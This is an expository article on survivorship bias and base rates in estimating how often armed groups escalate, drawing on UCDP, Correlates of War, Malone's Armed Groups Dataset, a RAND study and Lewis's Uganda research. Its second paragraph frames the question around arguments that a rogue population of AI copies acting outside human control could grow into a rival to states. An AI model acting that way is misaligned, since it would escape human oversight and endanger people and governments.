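# Survivorship bias and base rates in the study of armed groups that escalated

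## Survivorship bias, base rates and the stages of escalation

An armed group is a named, organised non-state body that uses violence. Its aims may be political, as with rebels and militants, or economic, as with gangs, cartels and pirates. A few such groups have grown strong enough to threaten states. The Islamic State captured cities in Iraq and Syria in 2014 and governed them. The Medellín cartel, a Colombian cocaine-trafficking organisation, spent much of the 1980s bombing and assassinating its opponents to stop the government from extraditing traffickers to the United States. Colombia's 1991 constitution then banned the extradition of native-born citizens. These cases don't show how many other groups formed and came to nothing.

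How often small armed groups escalate affects how much a government should fear a new one, and whether the usual explanations of success hold up when failed groups are included. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question because some of them argue that a rogue AI population (many running copies of AI systems that act outside human control and maintain themselves) could grow from a small start into a rival to states. They cite human groups that did so, but these precedents are weaker evidence if many similar groups tried and failed.

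Armed groups are difficult to count. In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis (2020) points out that most recent studies of how internal conflicts start rely on datasets that do not capture the start of the violence. Counting also requires defining some terms first, the most important of which is survivorship bias, which has a well-known illustration from the Second World War.

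### Aircraft that did not return

Survivorship bias is the error that arises when failed cases are missing from the record or sample. In the popular version of a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked for the American military, officers wanted to armour bombers where the returning planes had the most holes. Wald told them to armour the engines, where the returning planes had few holes, because planes hit there were not coming back.

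In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about what the military should do. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced the familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who made it around 2005 and showed it in talks on web design. W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on the research group, is a good witness for the core of the story. He wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on what Wallis called good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft. If so, a hit was most likely to bring a plane down in the places where returning planes had few holes.

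Most of the memoranda deal with a related problem, the chance that a plane survives a hit when nobody can inspect the planes that were lost. Casselman works through an example. Of 400 planes sent out, 380 return: 320 without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Anyone who looked only at the airfield would see 60 planes that took hits, all of which got home. Wald also knew that 400 had left. Suppose that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. Then for every plane that came back with two hits, 1/q² planes would have taken two hits if the bullets had been harmless. The same reasoning applies to the other rows, and the totals must add up to the 80 planes that did not come home untouched:

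32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

Under these assumptions, q is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. From that value, we can estimate that about 12 of the 20 missing planes were lost to the first hit.

Wald could estimate the damage to the missing planes because he knew how many had taken off. Researchers who study armed groups can see the groups that survived, but they do not know how many formed, because small groups form in secret and some break up before a reporter or an official notices them. Wald could also assume that the missing planes were all lost to the same cause. Researchers cannot assume this about armed groups, because police arrest some, rivals absorb others, and some disband when their members go home.

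### One hundred invented groups

Suppose 100 armed groups form in one country over twenty years. Forty survive their first year. Twenty of those forty go on to fight the government in a conflict that kills at least 25 people in a single year. Eight of the twenty reach a year with 1,000 deaths, and two of the eight take the capital.

A base rate is the share of a defined set of groups, called the reference class, that reached a defined outcome. If the reference class is all 100 groups, the base rate of taking the capital is 2 of 100, or 2%. Suppose the archives cover only the 20 groups that reached 25 deaths. A historian who counts every group in the archives gets 2 of 20, or 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but 10% is five times too high as an estimate of a newly formed group's chance of taking the capital.

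Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain, and it can mislead even when the records are perfect. If a researcher wants to know why some groups reach 1,000 deaths, she might study the eight groups out of 100 that did and find that six had a foreign sponsor. Whether this explains anything depends on how many of the other 92 had sponsors, which the eight case studies can't show. These 92 are the negative cases, groups that could have escalated and did not. If 69 of them had sponsors, then 6 of 75 sponsored groups reached 1,000 deaths (8%) and so did 2 of 25 unsponsored ones (8%), and sponsorship made no difference. If only 4 of them had sponsors, the comparison is 6 of 10 (60%) against 2 of 90 (about 2%), and sponsorship looks very important.

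The researcher can correct this by returning to the archive for its negative cases. Survivorship bias is harder to correct because someone has to find the groups missing from the archive.

### The stages of escalation

Escalation is a group's move from one stage of power to a higher one, and a claim about it means little unless it specifies the stage. For groups with political aims, researchers can try to take measurements at five points.

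In the first stage, the group forms. A nascent group is an armed group at this stage, before it can sustain violence against a state. The Lord's Resistance Army, which later abducted roughly 25,000 children in northern Uganda, started as a small band with few weapons that tried to win villagers over, often with songs. Lewis writes that it then looked much like the fifteen other rebel groups that have formed in Uganda since 1986. Formation is also the hardest stage for researchers to observe. Most definitions require a group to have a name, but nascent groups often do not have one yet, which leaves some doubt about when a group began.

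Next, a group survives its first year or becomes viable. Lewis calls a rebel group viable if it passes a "minimal threshold of threatening the authority of the central government", a phrase Merriman reports in *Kinship and insurgency* from a talk Lewis gave in 2020. Lewis's research poster *Initiating Insurgency* sets that threshold at having a base on the country's territory for three months, with at least 100 troops. The two tests differ, because a dozen people hiding in a city can survive a year without coming close to viability, and a group with 100 troops and a forest camp can be viable after three months but no longer exist after ten.

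The next stage is 25 battle deaths in a year, followed by either 1,000 in a year or the control of territory, and finally the capture of the central government or the founding of a new state. State-threatening power is the ability to hold territory against a state, impose national policy on it or replace its government. Death counts are an imperfect measure of this power because a group can fight a very bloody war without having any of these abilities.

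### What 25 and 1,000 deaths measure

A battle-death threshold is the yearly number of battle-related deaths at which a dataset counts a conflict. The usual thresholds are 25 and 1,000, but these are conventions. Our World in Data's *Counting conflict deaths* describes sources that start at 500 deaths and others that include conflicts in which nobody died.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research programme at Uppsala University in Sweden, records a conflict only when fighting between a government and an organised opponent kills at least 25 people in a calendar year (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*). The two sides must be fighting over who governs or over a territory, and the opponent must have announced a name. Coders count deaths separately for each pairing of a government with one opposing group. If two rebel groups fight the same army and 20 people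 die in each conflict, neither is recorded, although 40 people have died. Thirty deaths between November and February may also fall short in both years, though the same number between June and September would qualify. In Eritrea the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the conflict did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later.

UCDP counts the deaths of fighters on both sides and of civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. The 25-death threshold therefore measures how deadly the fighting was, and only indirectly how strong the group was. If soldiers find the camp of a new rebel group that has a name and a declared aim, and kill thirty of its members in a firefight, the group crosses the threshold on the day it is destroyed. UCDP's coders also want some verification for each death, so a group fighting far from any reporter may kill more people than its entry suggests,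 or have no entry.

The 1,000 mark has different meanings in two datasets. UCDP calls a conflict a war in any calendar year with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths and minor in a year with 25 to 999. Correlates of War, an older project begun by the political scientists J. David Singer and Melvin Small, lists no wars below 1,000. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that Singer and Small judged this figure to be the level of hostilities that separates war from other types of conflict. They did not offer it as a test of whether a rebel group could bring down a government.

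UCDP and Correlates of War also count deaths differently. Correlates of War's *Codebook for Intra state v5.1* (2020) requires 1,000 deaths among combatants within twelve months. If 700 fighters and 500 civilians caught between them died in a year of fighting, UCDP would record a war but Correlates of War would not. Correlates of War also requires sustained combat, which excludes massacres of prisoners and other one-sided killing, and Singer and Small's original definition of civil war required effective resistance by both sides. The rebels who died in their camp would probably not meet that condition, however many there were.

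A group may hold a remote valley for years with few deaths because the army does not think the valley is worth a battle. Researchers who place a group at the fourth stage therefore have to state whether it qualified by the number of deaths or by the territory it held.

The last stage is easier to observe, at least where a capital falls. UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, so a rebel victory can usually be dated. The founding of a state is harder to classify. Under Pettersson's rules, an unrecognised government counts as a state only if the recognised government that used to control the territory does not dispute its sovereignty. The Iraqi and Syrian governments both disputed the Islamic State's sovereignty. By this standard, the Islamic State, the most famous recent example of an armed group declaring a state, did not found one and belongs at the territorial stage.

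### Gangs and cartels

These measures suit groups that want to govern or secede, but they suit criminal groups badly, partly because of how scholars have divided up the work. *Criminal Politics*, an article on organised crime and the state, argues that political science has limited the study of political violence to groups with formal ambitions towards the state, and so lacks the vocabulary to describe how cartels, mafias and gangs matter for politics. The UCDP rules reflect this division by placing fighting between Mexican cartels in a separate category of conflict between non-state groups. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* attributes around 14,500 deaths in 2025 to that category. If a cartel fights the police over drug routes without declaring a claim to the government or to a territory, the fighting does not count as a state-based conflict, however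 many people die.

Criminal groups need a parallel set of stages. The lowest relevant stage is ruling a neighbourhood, which means settling disputes, providing security and collecting something like taxes. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Gang rule* that millions of people worldwide live under criminal governance, including people in strong states. The next stage is corrupting national institutions, so that judges, police commanders or legislators protect the group. The highest stage is forcing national policy to change, usually by using violence against officials and the public until the government gives way.

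Trafficking organisations follow the stages of escalation in a looser order than rebels do, since they can bribe a minister without ever having controlled territory. The record of nascent rebels mainly omits the failures. At the middle stage, the record of trafficking organisations may have the opposite bias, because successful corruption stays hidden and the cases that reach court are the ones that went wrong.

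Real groups can rank high on one measure and low on another. The Real IRA, a splinter of the Irish Republican Army, killed 29 people with a single car bomb at Omagh in Northern Ireland in 1998, and Pettersson cites that bombing as one event that exceeded the yearly minimum on its own. The group passed the 25-death stage but controlled no territory, so it lacked the base that viability requires. The combos, neighbourhood gangs in Medellín, tax residents and keep order. Several of their leaders told Blattman and colleagues that they do this chiefly to protect their drug business. According to the University of Chicago's summary of *Gang rule*, orderly streets need fewer police patrols, and loyal residents are less likely to inform. A gang that succeeds at this avoids fighting the state, so a ranking by battle deaths would put it at the bottom, although it governs more of daily life than many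 rebels ever do. The Medellín cartel fought the state to end extradition and had no wish to replace it. Counted as a rebel group, it failed because it neither took the capital nor founded a state, but it helped to force a change in national policy, which is state-threatening power by the definition above.

### Why "how rare is escalation?" has no single answer

The table below illustrates the difficulty, using the same 100 invented groups throughout. Each row uses a different reference class, and each column a different outcome.

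| Reference class | Survived first year | 25 deaths in a year | 1,000 deaths in a year | Took the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups that formed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Groups that survived their first year | – | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Groups that reached 25 deaths | – | – | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Groups that reached 1,000 deaths | – | – | – | 2 of 8 (25%) |

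All ten figures are correct answers to the question of how often armed groups escalate, and they range from 2% to 50%. A writer can therefore call escalation rare or common and quote a true figure either way. Some real groups also skip stages. Coup plotters, for example, may take a capital with hardly any deaths.

Readers can make the same mistake with published figures. Uppsala University reports 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, of which 13, or 20%, were wars. That 20% is a share of conflicts, not the share of armed groups that escalate to war, and one conflict can involve several rebel groups. All 65 conflicts had already passed 25 deaths, and eight were between states. The figure also covers only one year, so it leaves out whatever the groups involved did before or will do next.

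Even the number of groups depends on the counting rule. When a rebel organisation splits during negotiations, UCDP treats the splinter as a new active group only once it has declared its own claim over government or territory and reached 25 deaths. A researcher who counted every splinter from the day it broke away would record more groups, and probably more failures, from the same events.

The results of a count also depend on when it stops, because a group that formed shortly before then has had little time to escalate. The Lord's Resistance Army formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates the onset of its conflict to 1993, so a researcher who ended a count of Ugandan rebel groups in 1992 would have recorded it as one that never reached war.

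## How many recorded rebel and militant groups escalated

About one in five armed groups with political aims that researchers have recorded since 1970 reached 25 battle deaths in a year, and about one in sixteen reached 1,000. Perhaps one to five in a hundred took power or founded a state, but that estimate is based on combining samples that are not directly comparable. The battle-death figures come from the Armed Groups Dataset, which the political scientist Iris Malone built to include groups that earlier datasets left out.

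### The Armed Groups Dataset

The dataset covers 1,343 armed groups from around the world that were active between 1970 and 2012. Some fought more than one government, so the dataset pairs each group with each state it targeted, which gives 1,432 pairings. Each pairing has a single entry for its whole history. The entry records features of the group, such as whether its first members included former soldiers, police officers or rebels, whether it had a political wing, and whether it began as a splinter of another group.

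Rubin and Malone (2024) explain in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* that, until recently, information about how groups were organised existed only for those that had passed some threshold of violence, such as 25, 100 or 1,000 deaths in a year. Researchers could use it to study why small wars become large ones, but not why a group comes to fight a war at all, because every group in the data had done so. The Armed Groups Dataset therefore goes below these thresholds, adding groups such as the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group that never escalated to civil war despite support from Egypt, Iraq and Libya.

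Rubin and Malone included 1,198 of the groups in their count, in 1,274 pairings. They left out groups that had only attacked a government outside its own territory, for instance at its embassies, because the dataset lacks key information about them. A group counted as fighting a civil war if it met UCDP's conditions, including 25 battle deaths in a year. Of the pairings, 260 (20.4%) met these conditions, and 78 of those 260 (30%, or 6.1% of all pairings) also reached 1,000 deaths in a year. The other 1,014 pairings (79.6%) never became civil wars by this definition. Rubin and Malone write that most armed groups stay in the nascent phase until they disappear.

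These are shares of pairings, and the share of groups could be a little different because there are 76 more pairings than groups. If the 260 pairings all involved different groups, then 260 of 1,198 groups (21.7%) passed 25 deaths. If all 76 extra pairings were among the 260 and involved groups already counted, the figure would be 184 of 1,198 (15.4%). The true share is between the two, probably near 21.7%, since few groups fight several governments at that level.

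The choice of groups affects the base rate more. The main sample of 1,274 includes groups with purely environmental or anarchist aims, such as the Earth Liberation Front, whose members set fire to property in the United States. Rubin and Malone removed these groups in an additional analysis. The Earth Liberation Front is a doubtful negative case, since it could hardly have fought a civil war without becoming a different organisation. An estimate of how often would-be rebels escalate should exclude such groups, which would raise the base rate. If there were 100 of them and none had passed the threshold, the share would be 260 of 1,174 (22.1%).

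In her doctoral dissertation, *Insurgency formation and civil war onset*, for which she first collected the data, Malone (2019) counted 1,582 groups over the same years, 239 more than the published dataset. If each of those 239 had one target state and none passed 25 deaths, adding them back would lower the share of groups that passed 25 deaths from 20.4% to 17.2% (260 of 1,513), and the share that reached 1,000 deaths from 6.1% to 5.2% (78 of 1,513). The shares therefore depend little on which of the small groups she found Malone chose to include, though including groups that nobody found could change them a great deal.

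Other researchers start from a much narrower list. *Organizational Capacity and Constituency Dominance*, a study of why some militant groups wage sustained insurgencies, uses a sample of 246 prominent groups from 1970 to 2007. This sample is sensible for comparing well-documented organisations but a poor source for a base rate, because groups often become prominent by escalating.

### How terrorist groups ended

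The battle-death counts measure how violent a group's campaign became but not whether the group won. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined the outcomes of 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. It defined a terrorist group as a non-state organisation, with at least some central direction, that uses politically motivated violence against noncombatants to frighten an audience. This definition covers many rebel groups as well as small urban cells.

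Jones and Libicki took their groups from a RAND database of terrorist incidents. Until 1998 that database tracked only international incidents, so a group that bombed only targets in its own country in 1975 was less likely to appear in it. They also suggest that small groups in rich countries with many news outlets may be more likely to appear than similar groups in poorer countries.

Each group that had ended was assigned one main reason for ending. The table shows the number of groups for each reason and the corresponding share, calculated with three different denominators.

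| Fate by 2006 | Groups | Share of all 648 | Share of the 404 that ended | Share of the 268 that ended without splintering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 37.7% | – | – |
| Splintered | 136 | 21.0% | 33.7% | – |
| Joined politics | 114 | 17.6% | 28.2% | 42.5% |
| Police and intelligence work | 107 | 16.5% | 26.5% | 39.9% |
| Victory | 27 | 4.2% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| Military force | 20 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

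The 10% victory rate in the study's summary is a share of the 268 groups in the last column. Jones and Libicki left out the splintered groups because their members had joined or founded other groups and gone on using terrorism. This is reasonable for a study of how terrorism stops, but an estimate of a new group's chance of winning should include them, because a group that falls apart and loses its members to rivals has failed. With the splintered groups included, 27 of 404 (6.7%) won.

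Fewer than 27 groups took power. The study counts a group as victorious if it gave up terrorism because its goals had been achieved. Those goals were usually narrow, such as a change in one policy, and the group need not have brought them about. Several organisations that wanted an independent Armenia, including the Armenian Resistance Group, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, although they had nothing to do with the collapse. Jones and Libicki treat the African National Congress, whose leader Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa, as one of the few important cases in which terrorism contributed to the result. No group that sought a social revolution or a multinational empire won.

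Some groups that gained real power are in the politics row instead. Renamo, a rebel movement in Mozambique, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly two years later. The FMLN, a coalition of left-wing guerrillas in El Salvador, disarmed under a 1992 agreement and became a legal party, and its candidate won the presidency in 2009. The same row also includes groups like the Totally Anti-War Group, French leftists who turned to terrorism in 2001 over the war in Afghanistan and soon stopped. The total of 114 therefore doesn't show how many groups won a share of government and how many merely gave up.

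Size separates the groups more sharply. Nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members at their peak. Lewis requires a viable group to have at least 100 troops, so at most about a third could have passed her test, whatever bases they held. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won, while the 30 groups with more than 10,000 won more than 25% of the time. This doesn't prove that size brings victory, since people also join a movement that looks likely to win.

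Jones and Libicki report separate results for groups that fought insurgencies. They define an insurgency as an internal conflict in which a group tries to overthrow the government or secede, and which kills more than 1,000 people in total and more than 100 on each side. Of those groups that had ended, nearly 50% had negotiated a settlement, 25% had won and 19% had lost to military force. The summary gives these percentages without the counts. The second chapter puts military defeat at 25% instead of 19%, so the figure for victory should also be treated as approximate.

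### How UCDP records the end of a conflict

UCDP has its own data on how conflicts end, which Joakim Kreutz maintains. The version described in Kreutz (2021), *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*, covers 1946 to 2019 and sorts endings into six outcomes: a peace agreement, a ceasefire, victory for the government, victory for the rebels, low activity, and the disappearance of one of the parties. A rebel victory requires the rebels to oust the government or comprehensively defeat it, which is a much stricter test than Jones and Libicki's and closer to what most people mean by winning a war.

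UCDP counts episodes rather than groups, and an episode ends whenever a year with at least 25 deaths is followed by a year with fewer. Suppose a rebel group fights for three years, lies low for one, fights for another four and then captures the capital. This counts as two episodes, one that ended in low activity and one that ended in victory. The rebel victory rate is therefore 50% when counted by episode and 100% when counted by group. Groups that stop and restart will make rebel victory look less common in a dataset of episodes than in one that counts each group once.

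The low-activity category can also include groups that the army has nearly destroyed, groups that are exploring negotiations, and groups whose factions are fighting each other. Kreutz gives the example of the GIA, an Algerian Islamist group whose conflict UCDP recorded as ending through low activity in 2003. The group carried out occasional attacks in the next two years, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which was still fighting. The recorded outcome did not change, because coders look only at the last active year and the first inactive one.

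A party may also disappear from the data by joining a larger group. In El Salvador, the guerrilla groups that formed an alliance stopped appearing as separate parties in UCDP's records for 1981. Their members were fighting as part of the FMLN, so it would be wrong to count their disappearance as failure.

### How many took power

No dataset follows groups from their formation to the capture of a capital, so estimating how many get that far means multiplying shares from different samples. Jones and Libicki's outcome data have one entry per group, so they fit the Armed Groups Dataset better than UCDP's do.

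Their definition of an insurgency falls between the two thresholds that Rubin and Malone used. A war that kills 1,000 people in one year has practically met it already, whereas a conflict that kills 30 people in its worst year may never get there. The number of insurgencies among the 1,274 pairings should therefore lie between 78 and 260. If a quarter of them ended in victory, the calculation is:

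- low estimate: 78 × 0.25 ≈ 20 victories, or 1.5% of 1,274
- high estimate: 260 × 0.25 = 65 victories, or 5.1% of 1,274

This calculation rests on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The first is that the insurgent groups in the RAND study, which all attacked civilians, won about as often as rebels in general. The second is that the rate for groups that had ended also applies to groups that were still fighting. The third is that each pairing is a separate group. The fourth is that every victory in an insurgency meant taking power or founding a state, although some may have been lesser victories.

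The high estimate also assumes that groups in small conflicts win as often as groups in large ones. This is probably false, since Jones and Libicki found that small groups win less often. The true figure is therefore more likely to be near the bottom of the range.

Listing winners by name provides a rough check. Between 1970 and 2012, rebels captured the capital and then governed in Cambodia (the Khmer Rouge, 1975), Nicaragua (the Sandinistas, 1979), Chad (twice, in 1982 and 1990, under different leaders), Uganda (1986), Ethiopia (1991), Rwanda (1994), Afghanistan (the Taliban, 1996) and Zaire (1997). Rebel movements also became the governments of two new states, Eritrea and South Sudan. This list is incomplete, but if all eleven groups are among the 1,198 in the sample, they make up 0.9% of it. The share that took power or founded a recognised state can hardly be much below 1%, and a range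 of 1% to 5% is reasonable.

The success rate is much higher if negotiated settlements count as success. About 75% of insurgent groups either won (25%) or settled (nearly 50%). On the same assumptions, between 59 and 195 of the 1,274 pairings (4.6% to 15.3%) would have ended in victory or a settlement. Some of those settlements brought rebels into government, and others gave them little beyond an amnesty.

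### States without recognition

Some armed groups end up running a de facto state, which controls territory and seeks independence but which few or no other countries recognise. Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, has governed itself since 1991. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers ran courts and a police force in the areas they held until the army destroyed them in 2009.

As with the Islamic State, UCDP does not count a de facto state as a state while the recognised government disputes its sovereignty, but a group that establishes one has clearly succeeded by the measure of state-threatening power. Well-known cases since 1970 include Somaliland, the Tamil Tigers' territory, Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria, Nagorno-Karabakh, and Chechnya between 1996 and 1999. If a different group in the sample established each of these seven, counting them would add 0.6 percentage points (7 of 1,198) to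 the share that succeeded.

Adding such cases to the total creates two problems. Eritrea's rebels governed their territory for two years before formal independence in 1993, so a researcher who combined a list of de facto states with a list of new states would count Eritrea twice. Also, some de facto states exist mainly because of a foreign army. Northern Cyprus exists because Turkey invaded the island in 1974, so it is weak evidence of what an armed group can do by itself.

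A total also depends on whether it covers every de facto state that ever existed or only those that exist now. A list of current ones leaves out those that were defeated, such as the Tamil Tigers' state and Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan retook in 2023. It also leaves out Eritrea, which became a recognized state.

### Groups that grew after the count stopped

The Armed Groups Dataset stops in 2012, when several of the most successful armed groups of recent years were small or new. Rubin and Malone note that the M23 began that year, when soldiers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo mutinied. It held the eastern city of Goma for a few days that November and lost its war a year later. It later resumed fighting and captured Goma again in January 2025. The Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, announced its existence in January 2012. It broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and became the core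 of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the offensive that captured Damascus in December 2024. The dataset could record at most the first year of either group.

The same problem affected one of Jones and Libicki's conclusions. Only 45 of the religious groups in their data, about 32%, had ended by 2006. Of these, 26 had splintered, 13 had been ended by policing and three by military force, three had turned to politics, and none had won. Jones and Libicki cited this record when they concluded that al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government was close to zero.

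Zero victories among 45 groups is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each group had an independent 5% chance of winning, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no winners (0.95 to the power of 45). More importantly, the other 68% of religious groups were still active, including those that had proved hardest to destroy. Religious groups as a class did better after 2006 than the 45 completed cases suggested. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus in 2024. Al-Qaeda itself has not overthrown a government, so the narrow prediction has held so far.

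The size of the correction for late growth is uncertain. Of the 648 groups in the study, 244 were still active. If they went on to win at the same rate as the groups that had ended (27 of 404), there would be about 16 more victories, and the share of all groups that won would rise from 4.2% (27 of 648) to 6.6% (43 of 648). The active groups might do better than that, because larger groups tend to last longer and win more often, or worse, if groups that have fought for decades without winning are unlikely to win later.

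The usual remedy is to follow every group for the same length of time. A researcher could ask what share of groups passed 1,000 deaths within ten years of forming, and count only groups that formed at least ten years before the data end. This requires dates for each stage. Malone recorded the timing of three stages for her dissertation, but Rubin and Malone describe the later dataset as a cross-section that lacks the dates needed to tell whether sponsorship came before or after the start of a war.

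Mergers make even that method difficult. JNIM, a jihadist organisation, formed in 2017 when several groups in the Sahel combined. By 2024 it operated in five West African countries, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). A researcher who tracks names would conclude that JNIM's predecessors ended and a new group escalated quickly, while one who tracks the fighters would conclude that groups already active in 2012 escalated slowly.

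### Rebels who became the government

Success can also remove a group from the data. An armed group is by definition a non-state body, so a group that takes over the state stops being one. Jones and Libicki's definition of a terrorist group likewise excludes governments. A historical dataset can still keep a winner's earlier record, with victory as its outcome, but a list of currently active groups leaves the winner out. The 244 groups still active at the end of the RAND study included none of the 27 that had won.

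Kreutz gives the Romanian revolution of 1989 as an example. When the National Salvation Front ousted Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime on 23 December, UCDP recorded a rebel victory. Fighting went on for two more days, with the Front now classed as the government and Ceaușescu's remaining forces as the rebels. When those forces lost on 25 December, UCDP recorded a government victory. A special rule ensures that the conflict as a whole counts as a rebel victory, but the data on pairs of opponents include both outcomes. A researcher who used the pairs without knowing this would find that rebels had won 1 of 2 contests.

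The starting date of a study can have a similar effect. Lewis's count of rebel groups in Uganda, which covers the Lord's Resistance Army and fifteen others, begins in 1986. That year the National Resistance Army, a rebel group formed five years earlier, captured Kampala, so the sixteen groups opposed a government run by former rebels. None of them took the capital, which makes the success rate 0 of 16. If the study had started in 1981, it would have included at least one success. Lewis had good reasons for her choice, since she wanted to compare groups that faced the same government. But when a sample starts with a new regime that is still in power, none of the groups in it can have overthrown that regime.

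### How many groups are fighting now

In 2025, the latest year with figures, UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving a state, in 35 countries. This is the highest number of such conflicts since the series began in 1946, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), an annual review of the data. Eight were between states, twice as many as in 2024. In the other 57, a government fought at least one armed group, so there were at least 57 pairings of a government with a group.

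The number of separate groups could be higher or lower than 57, because one conflict can involve several groups and one group may fight several governments. The Islamic State was active in at least 12 countries in 2024, according to PRIO, and a researcher could count its branches as one group or a dozen. The same review also recorded 75 conflicts in 2025 in which no government took part, the German broadcaster DW reported, and many of the groups in those conflicts are not included in the 57.

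The groups in such a yearly list are not typical of armed groups in general, because all of them have passed 25 deaths, which about four-fifths of the pairings in the Armed Groups Dataset never did. The list also overrepresents groups that last. Suppose that over ten years one group fights every year, and ten others fight for one year each, one after another. The long-lived group makes up half of each year's list, but it is only 1 of the 11 groups (9%) that fought during the decade.

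## Groups that failed too early to be recorded

About 6% of the pairings in the Armed Groups Dataset reached 1,000 deaths in a year. The true share is probably lower, because Malone could include only groups that someone had written about, and some groups fail before anyone does. The best evidence on these groups comes from Uganda, where Lewis tried to find every rebel group that had formed since 1986. She found sixteen, and only seven of them appear in UCDP's data. Nobody has done this for the whole world, so any correction to the global figures is partly a guess.

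### How a group goes unrecorded

Most rebel groups start in secret. Lewis argues that a new group in a weak state is usually so small and badly armed that even a weak army can destroy it after learning who the members are and where to find them. Nearby villagers often know both, and a few informers may be enough to end the group. If that happens in the first weeks, the only trace of the group may be some arrests.

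New groups can stay secret more easily where there are few reporters. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025), an article on how rebellions begin in remote places, reports that over 80% of the rebel groups in Lewis's data on Africa for 1997 to 2015 formed in rural areas. These areas tend to have few journalists and little internet access, and the people who compile lists of armed groups work mostly from the news.

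Other groups appear in the news as criminals. The same article argues that small, anonymous attacks help a new group get weapons and test how the local police and army respond, without revealing that the group means to fight the state. In northern Mozambique, Islamist insurgents carried out small attacks for months without claiming them, and the government at first dismissed the violence as crime. In El Salvador, observers could not tell whether attacks by the groups that later formed the FMLN were the work of guerrillas, ordinary criminals or off-duty officers. If the Mozambican army had destroyed the insurgents in those first months, the archives would contain a series of unexplained attacks but no record of a rebel group.

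Battle-death thresholds exclude many of the remaining groups. An *Appendix* on the origins of rebel groups lists the year each group formed and the year it met the threshold. The National Patriotic Front of Liberia did both in 1989. The Free Aceh Movement, which wanted independence for a province of Indonesia, formed in 1976 but didn't meet the threshold until 1989. Indonesian forces had largely crushed it by the end of the 1970s, and if it had not revived, it would be missing from any dataset with that threshold.

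Slow starts like this are common. In Malone's data, about 42% of the groups that went on to fight a large civil war spent at least their first year below 25 deaths. Fewer than a quarter of the African groups in Lewis's data carried out an attack with 25 recorded battle deaths in the year after they formed. A group that an army destroys in its first year is therefore usually absent from UCDP's records, even if it would have become dangerous later.

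These omissions spread because researchers reuse the same lists. The WAAR Project, a dataset on women in armed rebellion, takes its rebel groups from UCDP and is therefore subject to the same 25-death rule. Lewis reviewed ten leading political science journals from 2003 to 2019 and found 189 quantitative articles on the onset, incidence or recurrence of internal conflict. Of these, 147 (78%) relied on Correlates of War, the UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset or one of two similar lists.

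Historians who work from case studies face the same difficulty. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis 2014) cites Timothy Wickham-Crowley's study of Latin American guerrillas, which covers only the major movements. He knew that many others had appeared in the 1960s and that most had died early, but he wrote that these failures "left but few traces on the historical record".

### Every rebel group in Uganda since 1986

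Uganda offers a blanket amnesty to rebels who renounce violence, so former members of failed groups can talk freely about what they did. Lewis interviewed them across the country. She also interviewed local officials, civilians in the places where groups had formed, and the soldiers and intelligence officials who had fought the rebels. Larson and Lewis count a rebel group once it has a recognisable command structure and plans for a first attack on the state. Most datasets include a group only after it has attacked, and many require a certain number of deaths.

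Sixteen groups met this definition. Four of them passed Lewis's test of viability (three months with a base in the country and at least 100 troops): the Lord's Resistance Army, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. None of the other twelve held a base in the country for more than a month or two. A threshold of ten weeks would have given the same count.

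The table shows how the apparent chance of becoming viable changes with the list a researcher starts from.

| List of Ugandan groups since 1986 | Groups listed | Viable groups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 16 | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | at most 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Correlates of War | 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The Lord's Resistance Army is the only Ugandan group in Correlates of War, so someone who used that dataset alone would have no failed Ugandan group to compare it with. The UCDP/PRIO list is better because at least three of its seven Ugandan groups never became viable, although they reached 25 deaths in a year.

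Four of the 16 groups became viable, but 16 groups are too few for a precise base rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for a new group's chance of becoming viable runs from about 7% to 52%. The 25% figure needs no such interval as a description of Uganda, because Lewis tried to count every group there. The interval matters when someone applies the figure to another country, and even then it is probably too narrow because it assumes the 16 attempts were independent. Two of the four successes were connected, since the Lord's Resistance Army took in remnants of the Holy Spirit Movement after the Ugandan army defeated it.

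The count of sixteen may also be too low. Even Lewis's interviews could have missed a band whose members all died, or gave up after a few meetings and never mentioned it again.

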